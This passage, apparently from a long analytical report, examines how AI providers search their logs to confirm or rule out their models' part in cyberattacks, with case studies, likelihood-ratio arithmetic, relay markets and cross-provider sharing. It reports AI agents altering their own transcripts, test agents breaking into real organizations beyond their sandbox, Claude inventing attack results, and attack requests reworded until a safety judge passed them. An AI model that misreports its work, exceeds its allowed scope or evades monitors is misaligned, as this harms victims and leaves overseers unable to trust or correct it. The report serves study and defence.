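Outsiders have confirmed parts of the story. For *Public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace AI attack*, Kane used an AI coding agent to search for traces that the companies had not removed. The agent found a public archive that had automatically copied settings files from Hugging Face datasets. One was an attack file that named an OpenAI host as the place to download more code. This is good independent evidence that the attack used OpenAI's infrastructure, but it does not show which model wrote the file.

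A follow-up, *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, found two groups of accounts with different styles of attack script. Its investigators could not tell whether these came from two agents or from two phases of work by the same attacker. OpenAI's statement that two models took part might suggest two agents, but many agents ran on each model, and the scripts also became more sophisticated as the attack went on. Settling the question would require matching the scripts to individual test runs.

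OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine its records over a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analyzed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents posted to their main message board. They estimate that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

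This is much stronger evidence than a company's summary of its own logs, because the researchers could read what individual agents did and the reasoning they recorded. But OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report, though the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Their data was missing a small fraction of the activity, and because there was so much material, they relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes. They did not set out to check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

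Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had altered parts of their own transcripts in about 7 percent of the cases they evaluated, but OpenAI says the logs its monitors see were unaffected.

### Searching for victims that have not come forward

A provider can also start with its logs and look for victims, as Anthropic did after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have gained access to the internet. The tests were supposed to run in simulated networks, but some of the machines were mistakenly connected to the internet.

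The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organizations. They involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500:

| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data |
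| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company |
| An internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

Anthropic notified the three organizations on 27 July. It reached two, and neither had noticed the intrusion. A search that relied on indicators from victims would therefore have missed at least those two incidents. There was some outside evidence of the malicious package, because the public registry PyPI had detected and removed it after about an hour. But PyPI would have had no obvious reason to connect it with a test of Claude.

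The review was easier than a search for misuse by customers would be. Claude was not supposed to reach any real system in these tests, so Anthropic could look for internet access without judging anyone's intentions. Among customers, an authorized security test can look much like an attack. Anthropic also still had the transcripts. The earliest incidents took place in April, and a customer's unflagged API logs from then would have been deleted by July.

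With Anthropic's review, too, outsiders have to rely on the company's own search. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, which employs two of the researchers who examined OpenAI's transcripts. It planned to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the package incident but withheld the others to protect the affected organizations.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

When the attacker is a customer, outsiders usually have even less information. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations and broken into a handful of them. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002. GTG stands for "generative threat group", its label for attackers who misuse AI.

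The claims in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) rest on different evidence. The claim that the group used Claude is the most straightforward, because Anthropic could see the accounts and their requests. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days tracing its extent, banning accounts as it found them.

Anthropic also claimed that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the patterns of activity and on the number and speed of the requests, which at times reached several operations per second. It said the large amount of data going into Claude, compared with the text coming out, showed that the model was analyzing stolen information rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

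Speed is better evidence here than in the Mittwald case because Anthropic counted requests to Claude itself, whereas the victim in the Mittwald case saw only fast commands that an ordinary script could have sent. But the rate shows only that software was sending the requests. The report does not explain how Anthropic calculated the split of work between people and the model, so the 80 to 90 percent figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

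The claim about China rested on different evidence. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, explained some of it in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets suited the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. Anthropic's usage logs also showed that the group mostly worked from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m., took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

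The working hours are weak evidence on their own, since other countries share China's time zone and an attacker can choose when to work. The holiday and the overlap with known infrastructure would be more useful, but Anthropic did not publish enough detail to check them. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could run their own. She suggested they may have wanted publicity. Another possible explanation is that they found Claude better for the job.

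Many security researchers objected that the report had no indicators, such as domain names, file hashes or network addresses. Kevin Beaumont said on LinkedIn that it contained nothing defenders could act on. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes another researcher, known as djnn, who complained that little of the report was verifiable. The report did not name the open-source hacking tools the group had used. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models.

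Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but did not want to release them publicly. BleepingComputer reported, in an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, that Anthropic did not answer its requests for technical information.

Private sharing can protect some potential victims, but it does little to help organizations outside those agreements check their own logs. It also leaves the public dependent on recipients who may not be free to discuss what they received. The critics were right on this point. There may have been good reasons to withhold some indicators, such as protecting victims, but these would hardly apply to the names of common hacking tools.

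With published indicators, a victim might have found one of the attacker's network addresses in its logs. This would have confirmed that the attack took place, but not that Claude took part. To check Claude's involvement, an outsider would need to compare the provider's records with the victim's, for example by matching the time and content of Claude's tool calls to commands in the victim's logs. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for prompts, code samples and examples of failures, which would have been more useful than indicators for judging Claude's role.

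In October 2025, the security company Volexity published indicators for a hacking group it calls UTA0388, so other companies could check whether they had been targets. But Volexity had to infer that the group used LLMs from its nonsensical decisions, fast pace and wide variety of campaigns, and it acknowledged that no single piece of evidence was conclusive. Anthropic, by contrast, had direct evidence of the model's use but published little that others could check.

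A provider's logs can be misleading about what an attack achieved. During the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. An investigator who counted every success Claude reported would have overcounted the break-ins. Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, so it could not rule out that other models had helped.

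### What a provider can see and what others can check

Anthropic's September 2026 report is easier to check. It covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and for many of them it lists network addresses, domains, social media accounts or archived posts. It also shows how much of the evidence remains private:

| Operation | What Anthropic saw | What outsiders can check |
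|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites, which Anthropic traced to a French advertising agency | One account that generated articles in a fixed format | A technical identifier the sites shared; near-identical articles published within three minutes |
| Russian espionage against Ukraine and its allies | Claude building, running and repairing hacking tools | Malware names; a Microsoft report on the same method of theft and malware delivery |
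| Attacks on European political groups by a French speaker | A month of activity on stolen API keys | The attacker's network addresses and domains |
| Fake news aimed at rural Bangladesh | One person using 29 accounts, and a program that requested stories in batches | Matching videos on several platforms, but no full list of channels |

Public evidence can confirm that an operation existed and sometimes that its parts belonged together, but it rarely shows that Claude was involved. An archived Sputnik post, for example, proves that Sputnik published the text. Only Anthropic's logs can show that Claude wrote it first. An independent auditor could check this by comparing the log's timestamp with the time of publication, without making the whole conversation public.

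The provider also sees only part of an operation. In influence operations, Anthropic may see the planning and drafting, but it cannot follow the material once it leaves Claude, so it relies on public sources and other companies to find out what happened. An operator's own figures are not enough. In a Malaysian operation, dashboards built with Claude recorded millions of views and likes that Anthropic could not verify.

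Outsiders sometimes provide the first lead. Anthropic found the operator of a Russian influence campaign in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, which also independently confirmed the identities of people involved. It found a campaign in Kenya after OpenAI told it about a returning user on OpenAI's platform. In both cases, Anthropic could search its records for something specific instead of waiting for its classifiers to flag the activity.

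Stolen API keys were a common problem in these cases. Members of one criminal group stole a key from a victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. In the French speaker's campaign, software switched between stolen keys so that the attacker's requests would blend in with those of legitimate customers. To tell them apart, an investigator could compare network addresses, working hours and the content of requests before and after the theft.

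Anthropic also found a relay run by a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers. If one of these customers had used the relay for an attack, Anthropic's logs would not have contained the requests.

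## What it proves when a provider finds no match

If a provider searches its logs for traces of an attack and finds none, the result is *negative evidence*, a reason to think its models were not involved. Its strength depends on how much of the relevant traffic the provider could search and how likely the search was to find a match if one existed. Google made a prominent statement based on negative evidence in May 2026 but published neither figure.

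### Google's exclusion of Gemini

On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a *zero-day exploit*, code that attacks a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Criminal hackers planned to use it on a large scale against a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser. The exploit was a Python script that let an attacker with a valid login get past two-factor authentication. Google warned the maker and thinks it may have prevented the attack.

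Google had "high confidence" that an AI model had helped to find and exploit the flaw. The script had detailed help menus, a textbook layout and many docstrings that explained the code as if to a student. One docstring gave an invented score on CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. The flaw was a logical mistake by a developer, who had written an exception to the login rule into the code. Google argues that LLMs are good at spotting such mistakes and conventional scanners are not.

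This is fairly good evidence that the attacker used AI, although the type of flaw adds little because human researchers find logical mistakes too. Google may have been slightly less sure at first. SecurityWeek's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* quotes the report expressing high confidence that the attacker "likely" used AI, but a later copy of Google's text omits that word.

The evidence for excluding Gemini is much weaker. Google wrote only "we do not believe Gemini was used" and gave no reason. The docstrings and help menus can't be the reason, because many models include them in their code. Google might have compared the script with samples of Gemini's code, searched Gemini's logs, or only checked whether any known account of the hackers had used Gemini. These checks would justify very different levels of confidence.

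If Google did search its logs, readers would need to know which products and dates the search covered. The Miami Herald reported that the attempt took place within the previous couple of months, but that Google did not give the exact date. Since Google keeps some Gemini chats for 72 hours and others for 18 months or more, a search in May could have covered nearly all the relevant records or very few.

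What Google searched for also matters. A near-copy of the script in Gemini's stored outputs would have been much stronger evidence than prompts containing the administration tool's source code, which many developers probably show to AI models.

Google also told Bloomberg in a follow-up comment that it did not believe a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, had created the exploit, according to eWeek's *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*. O'Brien (2026), in *‘It’s here’*, reports the same conclusion as "most likely" and notes that Google did not reveal which model the hackers had used.

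Google normally couldn't search Anthropic's logs, so this exclusion probably had some other basis. Anthropic may have searched its own records and told Google the result. Google may also have judged Mythos unlikely because Anthropic had announced it only a month earlier and released it to a small group of trusted organizations. Google's comment covered only Mythos, so the hackers could have used another Claude model, a GPT model or an open-weight model.

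Public denials like this seem to be rare. The closest comparison may be OpenAI's finding that the account behind the SesameOp malware had barely used its services. That was much easier to establish because OpenAI already knew which account to examine. Google's claim covers every Gemini account, including any the hackers stole or bought.

### The weight of a clean search

Let c be the share of the relevant traffic that a provider has stored and can search, and let s be the probability that a search finds a match within that stored traffic. If the attacker used the provider's model, the search finds the match with probability cs and misses it with probability 1 − cs. If the attacker did not use the model, there is nothing to find, so the search always comes back clean (ignoring false matches). The likelihood ratio of a clean search is therefore 1 − cs:

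posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − cs)

Suppose investigators start with a 40 percent chance that the attacker used the provider's model. The provider can search 90 percent of the relevant traffic, and its search finds 70 percent of stored matches. It misses 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 37 percent of real uses, so after a clean search the probability is:

(0.4 × 0.37) / (0.4 × 0.37 + 0.6) = 0.148 / 0.748 ≈ 20 percent

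The table shows how this changes with other values, always starting from 40 percent. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Searchable traffic (c) | Stored matches found (s) | Real uses missed | Probability after a clean search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| 90% | 70% | 37% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 50% | 70% | 65% | 30% |
| 90% | 30% | 73% | 33% |
| 10% | 70% | 93% | 38% |

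A provider can't make up for missing logs by searching harder. If it can search only half of the traffic, even a perfect search leaves a probability of 25 percent.

The value of c should reflect the traffic an attacker might plausibly have sent, which may differ from a provider's traffic as a whole. Suppose a developer stores 95 percent of the requests it receives, but 40 percent of attackers who use its models go through cloud companies whose logs it can't search. Then c is 0.6 × 0.95 = 57 percent, and if s is 70 percent, a clean search lowers the probability only from 40 to 29 percent.

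Repeating a search helps only if the second search can find something the first one missed. In the original example, a second search of the same logs with an independent 70 percent chance of success would reduce the probability from 20 to 11 percent, but it would still miss the 10 percent of traffic that was never searchable. If the provider looked for the same sentence in the same way, the second search would barely change the probability.

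### Eliminating several providers

Investigators might hope to find the right provider by ruling out the others. Suppose they start with a 40 percent chance that provider A served the model, 30 percent for provider B, and 30 percent for everything else. Both providers search their logs and find nothing, and each search would miss 37 percent of real uses. Multiplying A's and B's shares by 0.37 gives 14.8 and 11.1, while everything else stays at 30. Dividing each by the new total of 55.9 gives:

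| Candidate | Before the searches | After two clean searches |
|---|---|---|
| Provider A | 40% | 26% |
| Provider B | 30% | 20% |
| Everything else | 30% | 54% |

"Everything else" is now the most likely category, but it combines several possibilities. If its original 30 percent consisted of 10 points for other commercial providers, 15 for open-weight models on private hardware and 5 for no AI at all, these become 18, 27 and 9 percent. An investigator who concluded that the attacker used an open-weight model would therefore have a 27 percent chance of being right. The probability for provider A is about the same, even though it has just reported finding no match.

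The category also includes A's own models if another company served them, as Amazon does with Claude. To rule out a model rather than one company's service, investigators need an answer from every company that runs it.

This calculation assumes that only one provider served the attacker. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a Chinese hacking group that used software to pool accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, so this assumption will sometimes be wrong. If the attacker used several providers, a match at one would not rule out the others.

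### Why a search can miss a real use

Some problems remove records from the provider's reach, which lowers c. Others make the records harder to recognize, which lowers s.

| Problem | Mainly lowers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | c | The provider did not keep the prompts and outputs |
| Model served by a cloud company | c | The developer may never have received the content |
| Late search | c | The provider has deleted unflagged records |
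| Stolen or resold account | s | The account details point to someone else |
| Relay | s, and sometimes c | Many users share one account, and the relay may use a cloud company |
| Vague indicator | s | The real match is lost among innocent ones |

When an attacker uses a stolen account, their prompts are still in the provider's log, under the account owner's name. A search for a distinctive credential or piece of code can find them, but a search that starts from the attacker's known email or network addresses will probably miss them.

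Demand for such accounts has grown. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, summarizes Google's finding that average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled this year. One intruder instead broke into a victim's cloud account and switched on AI services there. The cloud company's records would then show the victim as the customer, and the victim might not know it had an AI service whose logs needed checking.

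Okta, a company that sells login systems, examined data that malware had stolen from 5,871 computers. The data contained 561 session tokens for Anthropic, which can let someone into an account without a password, and 164 of them had not expired when the data appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The count for Google was 9,829, but Google uses one login for all its services, so the figure doesn't show how many Gemini users were affected.

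### The relay market

Relays range from openly run businesses to illegal resellers. OpenRouter, a well-known legitimate relay, reports 10 million users and more than 200 trillion tokens a month, according to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites an independent estimate that OpenRouter's earlier traffic was nearly 2 percent of the world's LLM use.

A large gray market sells access to Anthropic's models in China, where Anthropic does not offer them. Qian, in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, describes resellers called "transfer stations", which typically charge 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. Merchants supply the stations with accounts in bulk, and other resellers buy from the stations and sell to the public. Most customers are ordinary developers, students and researchers. Willison (2026), summarizing an investigation by Matt Lenhard, lists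 other sources of cheap access, including free trials, stolen credit cards and companies' unprotected support chatbots. An attacker's request could therefore appear in a provider's log as traffic from a company's support chatbot.

Sun and colleagues tested five open-source programs for running relays and found that none gave each customer a separate credential with the provider by default. Hundreds of people could look like one very busy customer to the provider.

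Pooling many users into one account makes weak indicators much less useful. In the earlier example, an innocent individual account had a 1 in 5 million chance of matching both the scanning tool and the victim's domain. In a pooled account with 900 users, there is about an 83 percent chance that someone runs the tool and a 9 percent chance that someone mentions the domain, so the account would match both about 7 percent of the time. The provider would need to find both in the same conversation before treating them as a match, and it might then miss an attacker who spread the work over several conversations.

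Providers have ways to recognize relays. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests analyzing data about the relays' network infrastructure. But identifying a relay does not identify its customer, and banning its account may not help for long, since Qian reports that a replacement can be running within hours. Identity checks can likewise identify the wrong person, because brokers recruit people in poorer countries to pass them on someone else's behalf.

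A relay can also send requests to a different company than investigators expect. Okta examined a service that advertised cheap access to Claude and explained that it pooled Amazon accounts with free credits for Bedrock. It charged 5 to 15 percent of the official price and had 881 users. Its models included Claude Opus 4.8, for which AWS does not retain prompts under the 2026 policies described earlier. If an attacker used that model through this service, Anthropic might have no record of the request and AWS might have only account and billing data. Both companies could honestly report finding no matching prompts.

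A second service's website showed a sample reply with an identifier typical of Google's cloud platform. Okta's test of the service produced no such identifiers, so the sample may have been out of date or the service may have used more than one route. An identifier in the attacker's session record would be better evidence of where a particular request went, provided the relay had not altered it.

The relay's operator may have the best records. Qian notes that the operator can store every prompt, reply and tool call, and that some Chinese developers say operators sell these logs. The difficulty is finding the operator. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 relays that researchers had used for published papers. Fifteen were run by individuals who gave no transparent identity information, and four had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

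### When the relay uses a different model

A provider can also be correct in finding no match when the attacker's files name its model, if a relay substituted another one, as the seller of fake access to Claude did. Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap to identify the models behind 24 services, eight at each of three relays. Eleven failed to match the model advertised. At two of the relays, the model sold as GPT-5 looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model. In a separate check with known models, the method wrongly flagged 3 percent of honest services and missed 5 percent of substitutions, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of the failures.

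The 45.83 percent figure overstates how often the method fails to identify the provider, though. In seven of the eleven failures, the closest match was another model from the same developer, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini. Only four of the 24 services, or about 17 percent, most closely matched a model from a different developer.

Suppose an attacker's settings file names provider A's model, reached through a relay, and investigators put the chance that the relay used another developer's model at 17 percent. A then searches its logs and finds nothing, but the search has the same 37 percent chance of missing a real use. The probability that the attacker used A's model falls from 83 to about 65 percent, so the label in the file is still more likely to be right than wrong. These figures are only illustrative, because three relays are too few to give a reliable rate and A's chance of missing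 traffic from a relay could be higher.

Poor answers don't prove substitution either. At all three relays, the model offered as Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 37 percent on a medical exam, compared with 83.82 percent through Google's API. Qian cites this as evidence of model swapping, but LLMmap, a fingerprint test, identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The relays may have changed the instructions or settings, or LLMmap may have missed a substitution.

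More recent results suggest the problem has continued. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the real model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the relay's accuracy with the official API's. In the first round, 7 of the 10 low-price relays differed from the official model, compared with 2 of the 10 that charged the official price or more. With so few relays, this difference between the price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

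The test can show that a relay's answers differ from the official model's, but it can't identify the model that produced them. It can also miss substitution by a closely related model. In simulations that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers, the test detected the substitution only 4 percent of the time when the replacements came from GPT-6 Luna, but every time when they came from Claude Haiku 4.5.

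When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, seven gained or lost a flag. Some of these changes may have been random variation, but an investigator who tests a relay months later can't assume it behaved the same way at the time of the attack. The sample also left out relays that had no English interface or accepted only cryptocurrency, which some attackers may prefer.

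### A search compared with the absence of an alert

Compared with the absence of an alert, a search that finds no match is stronger evidence that the provider's model wasn't used. An alert depends on a classifier recognizing a request as suspicious without knowing about the attack, whereas a search can use the victim's stolen passwords, file names and recovered code to find requests that looked harmless at the time.

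Suppose a provider's alerts catch 20 percent of real uses. If there is no alert, the probability that its model was used falls only from 40 percent to about 35 percent, whereas the search in the first example lowered it to 20 percent. The detection rate is again illustrative, and a provider with classifiers that were very good at recognizing attacks could do much better.

When OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face in July 2026, it could honestly have said that it had seen no sign of its models' involvement, even though the evidence was already in its records.

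The distinction can disappear if the provider searches too late. Six months after an attack, the surviving API logs may contain little except flagged requests, so investigators would learn hardly more from a search that found no match than they did from the absence of an alert.

"We have no evidence that our model was used" could mean either of these things, or that nobody looked. Investigators should ask which.

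### What a useful denial contains

To estimate c and s, investigators need more than a yes or no. A useful denial would state:

- **The services.** Which models and products the search covered, and whether it included cloud companies that run the same models.
- **The dates.** When the searched traffic took place, when the search happened, and what the provider had already deleted.
- **The gaps.** Roughly how much of the relevant traffic had zero retention or was otherwise unavailable.
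- **The indicators.** What the provider searched for, and whether it checked prompts, outputs and tool results or only account details.
- **The method.** Whether the search could find edited or translated text, or only exact copies.
- **The near misses.** How many possible matches the provider found and why it rejected them.
- **The measured success rate.** How often the same search finds known cases.

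Providers could measure the success rate by editing outputs from confirmed attack sessions the way attackers do, then running the usual search on them. If the search found 70 of 100 sessions, the estimate for s would be 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 60 to 78 percent. With c at 90 percent and a prior of 40 percent, the probability after a clean search would be between roughly 17 and 23 percent. The test cases would need to resemble the attack under investigation, because a search that reliably finds copied phishing emails may be poor at finding a short script.

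In the zero-day case, Google could have said that it had searched stored outputs from the Gemini app and API for near-copies of the script. It could also have given the dates searched and the approximate share of traffic it could not check, all without naming the hackers or the target.

Publishing all of this could help attackers choose a service that keeps no logs, and it could expose victims' private information, which some indicators contain. The provider could instead give the details to the victim or an independent auditor and publish a summary. It should at least be able to tell the public whether it searched its logs and what period the search covered.

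### The provider's interest in the answer

A provider usually benefits from finding no match, because a link to a serious attack can lead to bad publicity, lawsuits and questions from regulators. The provider also normally conducts the search itself. But a false denial could be more damaging than an admission if exposed. Session records might be found on the attacker's machine, as happened in several cases in 2026, an employee might reveal the logs, or a court might order the provider to produce them. A company that deletes relevant records may also face legal consequences.

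The risk that a false denial will be exposed varies, however. Outsiders can rarely check a provider's logs, and if the records no longer exist, nobody may ever be able to show that the denial was wrong. Reputation is therefore a weaker safeguard against false denials when an attack left little other evidence.

Google has some credibility here because it often reports misuse of its own models. The same May report describes a Chinese group using Gemini to develop software for managing an anonymization network, and Android malware that sent requests to Gemini. Admitting one more case might have done Google little harm, although a link to the first zero-day exploit it believed hackers had developed with AI would have attracted far more attention than the others. Google's exclusion of Mythos helped a competitor, so it is hard to explain as self-interest.

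Outright dishonesty may matter less than the coverage of the logs. In the first example, the probability that the provider's model assisted the attack is 20 percent after a reported clean search. A 10 percent chance that the provider would hide a match raises this to 22 percent. If the provider is honest but can search only 50 percent of its traffic instead of 90 percent, the probability rises from 20 to 30 percent.

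A more likely problem is that the provider doesn't search very hard. It can look for an exact copy of a script, find none and truthfully report no match, even though a search for near-copies would have found one. An auditor could guard against this by choosing the indicators and adding some known cases without telling the provider's investigators which they are.

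## Sharing evidence between providers

An attacker may use several providers in one operation. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes a low-skilled attacker who used stolen passwords and multiple commercial AI services to break into devices in February 2026. Each service probably had a record of only part of the work. Providers could fill the gaps by comparing records, but this could expose the conversations of people who had nothing to do with the attack.

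### Attacks split into harmless-looking requests

An attacker can divide an operation among sessions, accounts, models or providers. The attacker might ask for a list of a company's suppliers in one request, a script that compresses old files in another, and help with a login server error in a third, all similar to requests that many office workers make.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 users is an attacker, and each of these three requests is ten times as common among attackers as among other users. A provider that sees one of them would put the odds of an attack at about 1 to 1,000. If the requests are independent, someone who knew the same person had sent all three would put the odds at about 1 to 10, which might justify investigating the user further but not banning them.

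Mehta and colleagues built FragBench to test whether a provider could detect attacks divided in this way. They recreated each of their 24 real campaigns as a series of 4 to 16 requests, then made 100 variations of each series by changing details such as file names and addresses, which gave 25,400 requests. They reworded the requests until an AI safety judge that saw one request at a time let them through, and checked in an isolated environment that the combined requests still carried out the attack. As intended, the judge did little better than chance on the finished dataset.

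Their detector uses connections between requests instead. It represents each tool call as a point and links two points if, for example, one call follows the other in a session or both mention the same file path, hostname or network address. Links through very common items, such as a temporary folder, count for less. A classifier then scores the points in each connected group. Seven classifiers had F1 scores between 0.88 and 0.96, out of a maximum of 1.

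The classifiers would probably score lower on real traffic. The attack sessions came from real runs in the isolated environment, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the harmless sessions, including the results of their tool calls. The classifiers may partly have learned to distinguish generated results from real ones, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the two sets of sessions could differ in ways they did not measure.

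Rare attacks were also much harder to pick out. For the smallest campaign, the best classifier labeled 94.7 percent of events correctly but had an F1 of only 0.063. If it caught nearly all of the attack's events, then only about 3 percent of the events it flagged belonged to the attack.

FragBench contains no real provider logs, and its detector can see every session. If an attacker sent half the requests to a second provider, neither provider could link the two halves.

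Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, tried to link sessions that have no account in common. They imagined a company whose teams run separate AI agents, and an outsider who plants malicious instructions in the material those agents read. This is an attack on AI agents rather than one that uses them, but the problem of matching sessions is similar. All the agents' traffic passes through one proxy, which compares each pair of sessions:

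score = 0.6 × similarity of tool use + 0.4 × similarity of writing

Tool use includes the order of the calls and what the agent tried after an error. The researchers also measured timing, but gave it no weight because it did not improve the results during calibration.

The test used about 2,000 synthetic sessions, 70 percent of them harmless. The method scored a pair of sessions from the same campaign higher than a pair from different campaigns 82 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. Safety detectors that score one session at a time reached 52 percent when adapted to the same task.

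Much of the signal came from the writing style the researchers had assigned to each simulated attacker. The score fell to 60 percent in a harder test that compared pairs by one attacker writing in two styles with pairs by two attackers who shared a style. Tool use alone scored 69 percent, while writing alone scored 27 percent because it usually pointed to the wrong pair.

Even 82 percent would be too low to link sessions automatically. If providers pooled 10,000 suspicious sessions, they would have about 50 million pairs to compare. A threshold that wrongly linked 1 percent of unrelated pairs would produce about 500,000 false links. Park and colleagues recommend using the score to choose sessions for analysts to examine, not to block users. They did not test it across providers, which they note would require private set intersection or another method that protects privacy.

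### Existing channels

Companies already exchange some information about attacks, but most of the formal channels have other purposes.

| Channel | Who takes part | What they share | Has it identified a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Weaknesses in models, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | The Forum's reports describe no such case |
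| Direct contact | Any companies that choose to cooperate | Anything they agree on, such as credentials or account names | Yes |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | The US government and organizations that sign up | Technical signs of attacks | Not its purpose |
| White House AI and cybersecurity group | AI developers and essential services | Software vulnerabilities | Not its purpose |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | More than 120 organizations back the proposal | Incidents and near misses | Still a proposal in August 2026 |

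Members of the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that the large AI developers support, signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including profiling attackers and developing indicators. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards.

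It is less clear that the agreement lets a member ask whether another member's model assisted a particular attack. The Forum defines threats as attempts to gain unauthorized access to AI models or manipulate them. That definition would cover an attacker who jailbreaks a model, but perhaps not one who asks it for ordinary-looking code and uses the code against a hospital. The relays are not members, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose models appeared in several of the attacks described above. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier AI companies.

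Direct contact between companies has worked best so far. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by comparing credentials, an account and a hostname, and a tip from OpenAI helped Anthropic find the campaign in Kenya. In both cases, one company had something specific to ask about and knew whom to ask. A small company that has just been broken into may not know which AI provider to approach or have contacts at any of them.

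Governments could help by passing a victim's indicators to all the providers at once. The US Department of Homeland Security runs Automated Indicator Sharing, which sends indicators directly to participants' computers. Most of the indicators come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). A provider could search its logs for these indicators, but would need a way to report a match without revealing a customer's conversation to every participant.

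The newer US efforts focus on software vulnerabilities. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a group in which AI developers and essential services share information about vulnerabilities. Law360's *White House Unveils New AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* describes an effort to use AI to find and patch them.

In November 2026, a US AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which cites Reuters. Providers could use such reports to search their logs. But the government's cybersecurity agency is not on the White House task force, which could make it harder for the group to work with operators of critical infrastructure, according to experts cited in *As the White House touts its AI task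 force* (Geller, 2026).

In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for a permanent center where government and AI companies would combine information about threats. Her main example is from June 2026, when the government made Anthropic take down its Mythos and Fable models. In her view, the two sides had no agreed process or shared set of facts, so they improvised the rules. An urgent request for logs could run into the same problem, although that dispute was about access to a model rather than who had used one.

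Many industries have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), which collects reports of attacks from its members and sends out warnings. The White House's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI. SAFE, an industry proposal from August 2026, would do some of the same work. According to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), members would report incidents confidentially, notify affected organizations and analyze the causes together, with a focus on learning rather than blame. That may encourage companies to report, but a victim trying to identify the model responsible might learn little from an anonymized summary.

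### What to share

Some evidence that helps identify a model reveals little about its users. The list below is ordered roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Information | Usefulness for finding the model | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a malicious file | Low to moderate; normally finds only exact copies | Almost nothing about users |
| Domain of the attacker's server | Moderate; the attacker may have mentioned it in a prompt or tool call | Little, unless the attacker hijacked someone else's site |
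| Stolen random token | High; unrelated users are very unlikely to have it | The victim's identity, and access to its systems if the token still works |
| Fingerprint of a text | High for near-copies | Whether someone wrote a text that the recipient can guess |
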